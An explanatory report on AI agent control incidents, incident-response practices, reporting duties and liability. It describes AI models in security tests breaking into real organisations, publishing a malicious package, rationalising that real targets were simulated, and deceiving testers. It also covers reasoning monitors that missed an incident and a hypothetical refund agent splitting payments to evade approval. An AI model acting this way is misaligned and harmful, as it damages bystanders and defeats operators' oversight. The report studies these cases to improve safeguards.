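| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | That company, which lost credentials and user data and had records deleted | The model recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software | The owners of 15 systems that ran it, including a security company whose database the model then entered | PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour |
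| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | That company | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | The owners of those systems | Anthropic found the January incident in August |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching live would have had plenty of time to step in. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring, a check of every internet connection before the tests, or a more thorough review of the logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It had also turned off its products' safeguards against hacking, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them.

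*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Google and Meta also said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's case involved three companies, and NPR attributed Meta's breach of one outside firm to a sandbox error. The public accounts of these two cases are much less detailed than Anthropic's.

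A mistaken internet connection doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test, reported by the UK's AISI on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online with internet access that the testers had deliberately given it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that agents built on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions, and described deception in that test. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases.

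Nobody knows how many incidents there were. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Anthropic later searched about 481 million of its own records and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity, but Claude did the second stage of the search, and the result doesn't show how many incidents other companies had.

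### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It said the models had believed they were in a simulation. Mythos 5, for example, wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems' date was in 2026.

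By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements. Its staff had rerun the models from various points in the record, altering the evidence they saw to test whether they acted differently. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool result without the rest of the run were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system.

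Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue, and recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. The internal model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had cited in July as grounds for cautious optimism, may have been luck, since the model went on attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 looked somewhat better than before, and it went ahead much less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

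This verdict is more believable because it was harsher than the first one, and a company that investigates its own product has reasons to be lenient. Some of the evidence is still weak, particularly the attempts to read the models' internal states. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Better isolation would fix most of the problem if the July explanation is right, but models also need different training if the September one is. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, so isolation should be fixed first.

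### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives guidance on handling agent incidents. It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set, either to define the task or to keep people in charge. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside. The agencies now write "super intelligence" where most people write "AI".

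A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Suppose the refund agent, which needs staff approval for any refund above £50, splits a £120 refund into three payments of £40. That would be a control incident even if the customer deserved the money, because the agent bypassed staff approval. If the payment software blocked all three payments, the event would probably be a near-miss.

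The word "implicit" matters because Anthropic's prompts never specified which systems were off limits, so a definition that covered only written rules might have excluded its cases. The definition also covers cases where human error gave the agent an opening, since the agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration somebody left behind.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a customer hides an instruction in a receipt and the refund agent obeys it, the agencies regard the payment as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. They don't say why, but their distinction between control and cybersecurity incidents suggests a reason. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. An agent that obeys a thief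 is a tool in an ordinary attack, so investigators should look for the thief and the route the attack took. They have to examine the agent itself if nobody instructed it.

This is a sensible way to sort cases afterwards, but it helps little in the first hour, when nobody knows whether there was a hidden instruction. The shop has to stop the payments either way. The NSA (2026) also uses a looser description in its press release, covering significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. A payment caused by prompt injection would fit that description, but an escape that harmed nobody might not. Companies that count their incidents should use the formal definition, or their figures won't be comparable.

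### The ten practices

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although they say that deployers may use them too. The practices are voluntary and build on NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), its general guide for computer security teams. They fall into five stages, which can be compared with what Anthropic did before the guidance existed:

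| Stage | Practices | What happened in Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff | An open internet connection, and prompts without limits |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, though the earliest dated from April |
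| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | It stopped all cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | It set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without safeguards |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | It notified the three affected organisations and its partner three days after identifying the incidents, and the public three days later |

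Much of the preparation for agent incidents is familiar from ordinary security, including least privilege and a strict list of permitted network destinations. For agents in particular, developers should also specify what is in and out of scope, restrict the agent's ability to copy itself or leave messages for other agents, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their environment. Small errors therefore matter more. A forgotten internet connection might sit unused for years in an office, but a capable agent that spends 30 hours searching for a hidden file will probably find the connection.

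Companies should also write down in advance how they will respond to particular events, and build software that enforces those responses automatically. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, recommends that deployers draw up a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without stopping the business and the consequences of doing nothing. The agencies want companies to run drills, work with outside auditors, open a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and score incidents by severity. They leave a common severity scale for future work, so for now two companies could give the same incident different scores.

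**Detect.** The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that the leading companies do almost exactly that, because people can't read so much data. Anthropic's tests showed that monitors that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour.

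**Respond and recover.** The guidance calls for shutdown policies that specify when to take a model or test offline. Executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart, but only after being briefed on the risks. This makes it harder for a team under deadline pressure to restart a test on its own. But an executive who knows little about the system could approve whatever the team proposes, so the quality of the briefing matters.

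**Report.** The last three practices are about reporting incidents to the people affected, the government and the public. A company faces no penalty for skipping any of them.

### A faulty update at the shop

Suppose the firm that sells the refund agent issues an update at 10 p.m. on a Monday. The agent starts splitting every refund above £50 into smaller payments, which the payment software lets through because it checks each one separately. About 20 requests for refunds above £50 arrive every hour, averaging £120 each. At 1 a.m. the night supervisor notices that the queue of refunds awaiting approval has been empty for three hours.

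The supervisor should stop all payments immediately, without waiting for a manager. By then the agent has settled 60 large requests, worth £7,200, that staff should have decided. Because the shop holds every refund for two hours, only the first hour's payments, worth £2,400, have gone out. If staff normally refuse a quarter of large refunds, about £600 of that went to people who should not have received it. The supervisor also can't rule out an attack, so the agent should lose access to customer records until someone knows more.

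Before reinstalling the old version and returning to normal, staff should copy the agent's machine, both versions of its software, the logs of the 60 cases and the payment company's records, because reinstalling could overwrite the evidence. In a readiness checklist, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only say that it had found no sign of tampering. The hashes in the shop's log help it prove that nobody had tampered with its files.

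With this evidence, staff can run the same 60 requests through both versions in a sandbox. If the new version splits refunds and the old one doesn't, the update is almost certainly the cause. Staff should run each request several times because a single good run might be luck, as it may have been when Anthropic's internal model stopped its attack.

The shop then has to tell several parties, and each needs something different:

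| Who | When | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The payment company | That night | A list of payments to hold or query |
| The agent developer | That night | The version number and a few example cases |
| Customers | As soon as staff have decided their cases | Whether the refund stands, and the reason for any delay |
| The model developer | If the tests point to the model | Logs without customers' names |
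| The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator | Within 72 hours, if the fault exposed personal data in a way likely to put people at risk | What data, and how many people |

The agent developer needs to be told about the incident because other shops may have installed the same update, and only the developer can withdraw it everywhere. The developer is easy to overlook because it has lost nothing. If the incident involved only overpaid refunds, the shop would not have to report it to the data protection regulator.

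Before the agent restarts, the shop should be able to show four things:

1. Staff can reproduce the fault on the new version and cannot reproduce it on the version they plan to run.
2. The payment software now adds up all payments on an order before it applies the £50 limit, and it blocks split payments that staff send as a test.
3. The agent has handled 300 different old requests above £50 without splitting one, which suggests a fault rate below about 1%.
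4. The shop's records match the payment company's, so the agent won't pay anyone twice.

The second condition is the most important because it holds even if nobody discovers why the agent began to split refunds. The cause could easily remain unknown. Anthropic found no single cause when it searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. A senior manager should make the final decision after hearing what the staff still don't know, and could begin with a limit of £20.

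### Duties to report and voluntary sharing

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates two things that people often confuse. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that others can prevent the same failure. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, both require reporting:

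| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company that provides the system | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
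| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The model developer | The same kinds of serious incident | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
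| The US agencies' practices | Nobody; reporting is voluntary | A control incident | None |

The EU duty on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway, so the shop would probably not have to report its faulty update under either law.

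SB 53 probably did not require a report of Anthropic's four incidents either. They caused no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal anything from it. The EU's definition comes closer to covering them, because stolen user data and deleted records could count as serious harm to property or a breach of people's rights, but a lawyer could argue either side. A duty to report unauthorised entry into a third party's systems would have covered all four incidents, even without an injury.

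Another approach is to require victims to report incidents. The United States passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but the detailed rules were still pending in late September, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). Such a duty would have achieved little in Anthropic's first three cases, even if it had covered the victims. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

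Voluntary sharing can cover much more, including near-misses, which offer the same lessons with less harm. Anthropic published far more than either law would have required, six days after identifying the first three incidents. But a company that shares nothing faces no penalty, and one that shares a lot may look less safe than competitors that share less. Legal protection can ease some of these worries. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reported that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November to renew for ten years a 2015 law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats.

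Mandatory incident reporting and voluntary information sharing work best together. The first sets a minimum that a reluctant company can't avoid, and the second can handle the many smaller events that would overwhelm a regulator.

### The companies on the receiving end

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the US practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The summer's cases support this. The organisations Anthropic's models attacked had not consented, and at least two learned of the intrusion only because Anthropic told them. Anthropic did not discover until August that the early Opus 4.6 had entered other organisations' systems in January, so it could not have told the owners before then. Victims also depend on the responsible company for the best evidence, since only that company has the full record of what the agent did.

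The practices partly answer the objection. The eighth is for companies to coordinate with affected parties, and the second is for them to open a channel for outsiders' reports. Anthropic had notified everyone affected before the guidance existed. But victims can't insist on any of this, and a company that prefers silence can ignore the eighth practice as easily as the other nine. Parnes's criticism is therefore stronger about victims' rights than about the advice to companies. Liability law determines whether victims can recover their losses.

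Johnson also reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and private research organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, to investigate incidents, instead of using established incident response firms. These organisations know far more than such firms about how models behave, and the rerun experiments suggest that this knowledge matters. But an ordinary security firm would probably be better at working out what an intruder took from a victim's network, and victims need that help at least as much as they need expertise on model behaviour.

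Existing guidance on responsibilities may not cover bystanders. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, divides responsibilities between providers and consumers of AI, but a bystander is neither. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, which also leaves out bystanders.

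For now, potential victims have to prepare on their own. SANS asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company would owe its own customers. The shop should be able to answer those questions for its order database, including for a breach caused by an AI company it has never dealt with. It could start by asking that company for the full record of the agent's actions and a promise not to delete it.

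## Dividing duties among developers, deployers and regulators

Several companies contributed to the faulty update to the shop's refund agent, and each could reasonably argue that another should have caught the problem. Companies can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand who builds each safeguard, who configures it and who checks it.

### Ten principles and who carries them out

Casper and Mindermann propose a division of duties among developers, deployers and regulators in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The report came out of a meeting of researchers, AI companies and officials that Singapore organised in May 2026. The writers collected hazards from sources such as Chinese standards research and joint guidance from several cybersecurity agencies, and matched each hazard to a principle. They then looked for laws and official guidance that call for each principle,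 and for research papers and company documents that describe how to follow it. Participants and other experts reviewed the drafts.

When several companies or governments had independently reached the same answer, this was treated as a sign of convergence. Such agreement helps a deployer learn what is normal practice, but it is weak evidence that the practice works. Many of the documents are companies' descriptions of their own products, and several companies can adopt the same ineffective safeguard.

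| Principle | Agent developer builds | Deployer configures | Others supply or verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Permissions for each task, checks before tool calls | Access for its own setting, points where the agent must ask again | Cloud platform: isolated environments |
| Traceable identity | Credentials that show who authorised the agent | Rules for issuing and renewing credentials | Model developer: notice of material changes. Cloud platform: credentials that work only in the right environment |
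| Auditability | Logs, and a way for users to inspect them | Protection of the logs, alerts | Whoever coordinates several agents: consistent records |
| Validated deployment | Test environments and grading methods | Pass marks and the level of autonomy | Outside evaluator: independent tests |
| Adversarial resilience | Attacks on the whole agent | Tests of its own tools and connections | Model developer: attacks on the model. Cloud platform: scanning for weaknesses |
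| Multi-agent stability | Rules for delegation and shared information | Tests of agents together | All parties: controls across the system |
| Runtime assurance | Protection and checkpoints for memory | Separate sessions, thresholds for stepping in | Cloud platform: sessions that leave nothing behind. Independent monitor: detection of drift |
| Interruptibility | Stop controls outside the agent's reasoning | When to slow, pause or end | Whoever controls the environment: reversal of effects |
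| Legibility | Readable explanations | Which decisions to flag to users | Industry: common ways for agents to explain actions |
| Human oversight | Means to pause and ask a person | Which actions need review | Whoever coordinates several agents: oversight of the whole chain |

In the table, agent developers and deployers have duties in every row, while model developers have separate duties in only two. Regulators have none, so the table doesn't show what a government should check.

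For validated deployment, the agent developer would give the shop a sandbox with a copy of the payment tool. The shop would decide what failure rate it can accept and the largest refund the agent may pay without approval, and an outside evaluator would test the agent under realistic conditions. This split makes sense because the developer knows how to build the tests and the shop knows what a wrong refund costs. But the row omits who pays the evaluator. An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, but if 500 shops each hired one, they would pay for much the same test 500 times. The developer could instead fund one test of the product and publish the full results, leaving each shop to test the agent on its own returns policy.

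Interruptibility is harder to divide, because stopping an agent and undoing its actions can fall to different companies. The agent developer builds the stop control, and the shop decides when to use it. Casper and Mindermann give the job of reversing the agent's effects to whoever controls the execution environment, which could be the deployer, the cloud platform or both. In the shop's case, the cloud platform can restore a machine, the shop can correct its order records, and only the payment company can cancel a payment on its way to a customer. If a contract promises only "rollback", each company could wait for the others to act. The shop should name one company to reverse each kind of action and set a deadline for doing so.

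Casper and Mindermann call their findings exploratory because the practices are new and countries agree on less than they do in older areas of AI safety. The findings cover agents that malfunction or that people attack or misuse, but not agents that work as engineered and pursue the wrong goal effectively. Some of the ten principles would still help against such an agent. Isolation, for example, would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents regardless of the models' goals. But following all ten would not rule out an agent that passes its tests and leaves an orderly log while working towards something nobody wanted.

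The companion report also leaves the retirement of agents to future work. This is a practical gap for the shop because a refund agent it stopped using last year may still have a working credential for the payment software.

### How OpenClaw moves duties to the deployer

The table is written for cases where one company builds an agent and another deploys it. With OpenClaw, the free agent software Shapira and colleagues used in their experiment, the person who installs it does much of both jobs. They choose the model, connect email and files, and decide whether the agent runs on a separate machine. Casper and Mindermann count OpenClaw and its derivatives among the fastest-growing open-source projects in history, so many people have taken on these duties, probably often without realising it.

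Huawei's cloud business warned that an agent running directly on the host machine has the user's permissions, and that an attacker who takes over the agent gains full control of the machine. It advised deployers to isolate the agent's network and not to save time by granting permissions with a single click. China's industry ministry told deployers to limit the agent to what its task needs and never to give it administrator privileges, and the country's computer emergency team called for complete logs.

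If the shop built its refund agent on OpenClaw, it would save the agent developer's fee. But it would have to write the payment limit, log and stop control itself, and it would have no supplier to call if the agent failed at 1 a.m. or to claim compensation from afterwards. A shop with good engineers could manage this, but someone who wants help sorting their email probably couldn't, even with advice about virtual private clouds.

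Open-source developers still have one important duty, to choose safe defaults. Many users never change the defaults, so a program that starts in a sandbox protects even people who don't know what a sandbox is. The EU's AI Act applies to free and open-source AI systems only if they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

### What developers disclose

A deployer that buys its agent needs to know which safeguards the developer has already built. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents, as they stood at the end of 2025. It used public documents and correspondence with the companies, and did not test the agents.

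| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results published | 25 |
| No information on outside testing | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No documented way to stop the agent, although it acts by itself | 4 |
| A published safety report on the agent, not only on its model | 4 |

Eight of the 45 items concerned safety and social impact, which made 240 entries across all 30 agents. The researchers found no information for 135 of them. Business agents, the kind the shop would buy, had the largest share of missing entries at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* looks at the 13 agents with the most autonomy, where disclosure matters most, and finds safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four.

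HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies assemble agents from templates, shows how duties pass to the customer. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but customers can turn this requirement off, and agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. HubSpot had an outside firm test its security but published neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use of the product and the customer cannot inspect the model.

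A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so a lack of published information does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four sent substantive comments. Some counts also depend on definitions. Their paper lists eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, while the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives five.

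Some developers have published more since then. Anthropic's September 2026 system card includes an outside firm's prompt injection tests, and the company described its own agents' break-ins in detail. But its Claude Code was already the only product in the Index with information on all eight safety items, so these disclosures are little evidence of whether the companies that disclosed least now publish more. The shop should ask for unpublished test results before it signs a contract, and treat a refusal as a reason to give the agent less access.

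### Which rules bind anyone

Governments have published a great deal about agents, but very little of it is law.

| Document | Force in December 2026 | Whom it addresses | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, applying in stages until August 2028 | Companies that provide or deploy AI systems | Logs, human oversight and robustness for high-risk systems |
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, January 2026 | Advice | Mainly organisations that deploy agents | Limited access, approval at important points, clear responsibilities |
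| China's implementation opinion on agents, May 2026 | Government policy | Officials and the agent industry | A central platform for registering agents |
| US AI Agent Standards Initiative, 2026 | Voluntary, still in preparation | Industry | Common standards for agents |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments | Large AI companies | Internal safety teams and outside auditors |
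| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, May 2026 | Joint advice from several national cybersecurity agencies | Organisations that adopt agents | Care with failures that spread between agents |

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. An agent is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which includes choosing job applicants and judging whether a person can repay a loan, but not handling customer refunds.

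The provider, roughly the company that puts the agent on the market under its own name, sets the intended purpose through its instructions, contracts and advertising. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent presented as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Terms of service that forbid use in recruitment are not enough if the advertisements show the agent ranking applicants. Splitting the work between several agents may not avoid the classification either, because the guidelines assess complex and agentic systems as a whole, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines are a draft and not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

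A deployer can also become a provider by changing an agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one. If the shop's managers set the refund agent to screen applications for warehouse jobs, the shop takes on the provider's duties, even though it did not write the agent and may know little about how it works.

For high-risk systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logs throughout the system's lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people intervene, stop the system and override or reverse its output. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including the risk that a system which keeps learning will feed its errors into later decisions. The provider must build these features. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign competent people to oversight and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. This division is close to the one Casper and Mindermann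 propose, but the Act adds penalties for companies that ignore it.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Annex III duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The EU published the change on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Garrigues. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026. Companies that follow such standards can presume that they comply, but most of the standards are still unpublished.

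*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This follows fairly directly from the duties to keep logs and manage risks, and it gives providers a good reason to restrict an agent's memory and tools. A provider that can detect and explain drift in a high-risk agent may still comply. The paper recommends starting with an inventory of everything the agent does, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The shop could also benefit from such an inventory, even though its agent is not high-risk.

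Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people, including ordinary customer service agents, so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. The shop is British, so the Act matters to it only if its agent serves customers in the EU. Business platforms in the Index generally left this disclosure to their business customers. A provider that still does so may be relying on someone else to perform its own legal duty.

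The Commission also has powers over the developers of general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Ignoring the Commission is a legal risk for a company, unlike ignoring advice, because the Commission can fine it.

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes Singapore's framework as non-binding and the first of its kind. Under the framework, organisations should require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour, and wherever users have set their own limits. They should also audit whether human approvals work, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Deployers remain accountable for what their agents do and should agree on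 responsibilities with their suppliers. The shop could use much of this as a checklist for its contracts.

China's May 2026 opinion proposes a platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared abilities, connections and compliance certificates. This could help the payment company decide whether to trust a stranger's agent. But each entry would describe the agent only as its developer declared it, and a deployer could later connect the agent to new tools. Separately, Chinese standards bodies are working on a basic safety specification and on identity codes for agents.

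**The United States.** The AI Agent Standards Initiative may eventually produce detailed technical rules, but companies will be free to ignore them unless a law or contract requires them. The White House accord has firmer dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord could improve the models underneath many agents, but it places no duties on the firm that sells the refund agent or on the shop.

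### Who pays for the refund agent's mistakes

The shop doesn't need a law on AI agents to be liable for what its agent does. Most of its exposure comes from much older law, and the outcome depends on who suffers the loss. Under English law, it would look roughly like this:

| Loss | Likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses a valid refund of £32 | Customer against shop, under contract and consumer law | Few people go to court over £32 |
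| A faulty update overpays customers by £50,000 | Shop against agent developer, under contract | A cap on the developer's liability |
| The agent says a cracked lamp is safe, and it starts a fire | Customer against shop for negligence, and perhaps against the lamp's maker under product liability | Proving what caused the fire, and whether anyone was careless |
| An agent breaks into another company's systems | That company against the agent's operator, for negligence | Courts rarely compensate purely financial loss |

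**Contract** is the simplest case. A customer whose lamp arrives broken has a legal right to reject it within 30 days and get a refund. That right applies whether a person, an agent or other software refused the claim, and the customer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

The shop is in a weaker position against its supplier. Suppose it pays £1,000 a month for the agent, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If an update causes an overpayment of £50,000, the shop can recover at most £12,000 from the supplier and must find the other £38,000 elsewhere. It can usually demand mistaken payments back from customers, but some will have spent the money in good faith, and chasing 1,000 people for £50 each may cost more than it brings in. A court can strike down an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, though this is less likely when both sides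 are businesses that could have insured themselves.

The wording of the contract matters even for losses below the cap. A supplier that promises only reasonable care and skill can argue that it tested the update properly and was unlucky. The shop should ask for a specific promise, such as that the agent will never pay more than £50 on one order without approval. It would then only have to show that the agent exceeded that limit without approval. The shop probably has no contract with the model developer, so even if the model was at fault, it would have to claim against its own supplier and leave the supplier to pursue the developer.

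Someone who claims in negligence has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, a customer bought full-price tickets after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and awarded the customer about C$812. The decision does not bind English courts, but they are unlikely to let a company blame its software.

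Advice may acquire some legal force in negligence cases. A judge deciding what a careful deployer would have done in 2026 could look at the ten principles, Singapore's framework or the cybersecurity agencies' guidance. None of them would be decisive, but a shop that gave its agent unlimited access to payments, against the advice of several governments, would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably.

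**Product liability** law makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if the producer took every reasonable care. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers injury and damage to private property, but it is uncertain how far it applies to software delivered online. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It also helps injured people obtain evidence and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. However, it protects only individuals and does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help the shop recover £50,000 or a customer recover £32. If the agent's bad advice led to a fire in an EU customer's home, that customer might have a claim against the agent's developer as well as the shop.

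### Strict liability, compulsory insurance or existing law

Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one party to be accountable for every uncompensated harm an agent causes directly. Strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, comes closest to this.

The economic argument for it concerns how much risky activity a firm does, as well as how carefully the firm works. Suppose a firm runs security tests with agents that sometimes damage outsiders' systems. The tests earn the firm £45,000 a year after ordinary costs. Without good isolation, outsiders lose an average of £100,000 a year. Good isolation costs £20,000 and cuts their average loss to £30,000.

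Either rule gives the firm a reason to pay for isolation. Under negligence, a firm that has taken this care isn't liable for the remaining harm, so it earns £25,000 and keeps testing while outsiders lose £30,000. Under strict liability, the firm must also pay that £30,000, so it loses £5,000 by testing and will either stop or find better isolation. Strict liability also means victims don't have to prove what a careful firm would have done with such a new technology.

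In the same example, if finding flaws through the tests benefits the public by £10,000 a year, strict liability would end tests that bring society a net gain of £5,000 a year. It could also discourage small firms and volunteers who write free software. A court would still have to decide which company in the chain should pay.

Strict liability would change little for the shop's customers, because the shop already has to honour valid refunds regardless of fault. It would add little between the shop and its supplier, because they can negotiate. The case for it is strongest when the people harmed never chose to deal with the agent. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had no contract with the company and could not have negotiated one. A narrow rule could make an agent's operator pay for the harm, including financial loss, when the agent enters other people's systems without authorisation.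 The operator is usually best placed to prevent this harm because it chooses the agent's access and network connection. It could then claim against a supplier whose mistake made the entry possible.

Even strict liability does little for victims if the company responsible cannot pay. Compulsory insurance would address this, as it does for drivers. Britain has adapted motor insurance to automated vehicles. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then claim against the manufacturer. Under a similar arrangement, someone harmed by an agent would not have to work out whether the model, the scaffolding or the deployer was at fault. Insurers could also charge less to companies that set firm limits on their agents and keep good logs.

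Insurers don't yet have much to base their prices on, and Casper and Mindermann describe methods for pricing agent failures and assigning responsibility as still at an early stage. A more basic problem is that many agents can fail together. If 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of losing £50,000, their losses will average £500,000 a year in total. If the failures are independent, the total will exceed £1 million in fewer than one year in 200, so an insurer can cover it with modest reserves. If all the shops use the same model and always fail together, the average is the same, but claims will reach £50 million in about one year in 100.

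Real agents will fall somewhere between these extremes, but nearly all the agents in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, which is reason to worry. An insurer would have to charge much more than £500, exclude failures of the shared model or limit its total payout. An exclusion would remove cover for the event that could ruin many deployers at once.

Requiring every deployer to buy insurance would therefore be premature, and would waste money when the agent just sorts complaints into folders. The requirement makes more sense for deployers whose agents could do outsiders far more damage than the deployer could pay for. Regulators could begin by requiring those deployers to show that they can cover a set amount, through insurance or their own reserves, and raise the amount as insurers learn more.

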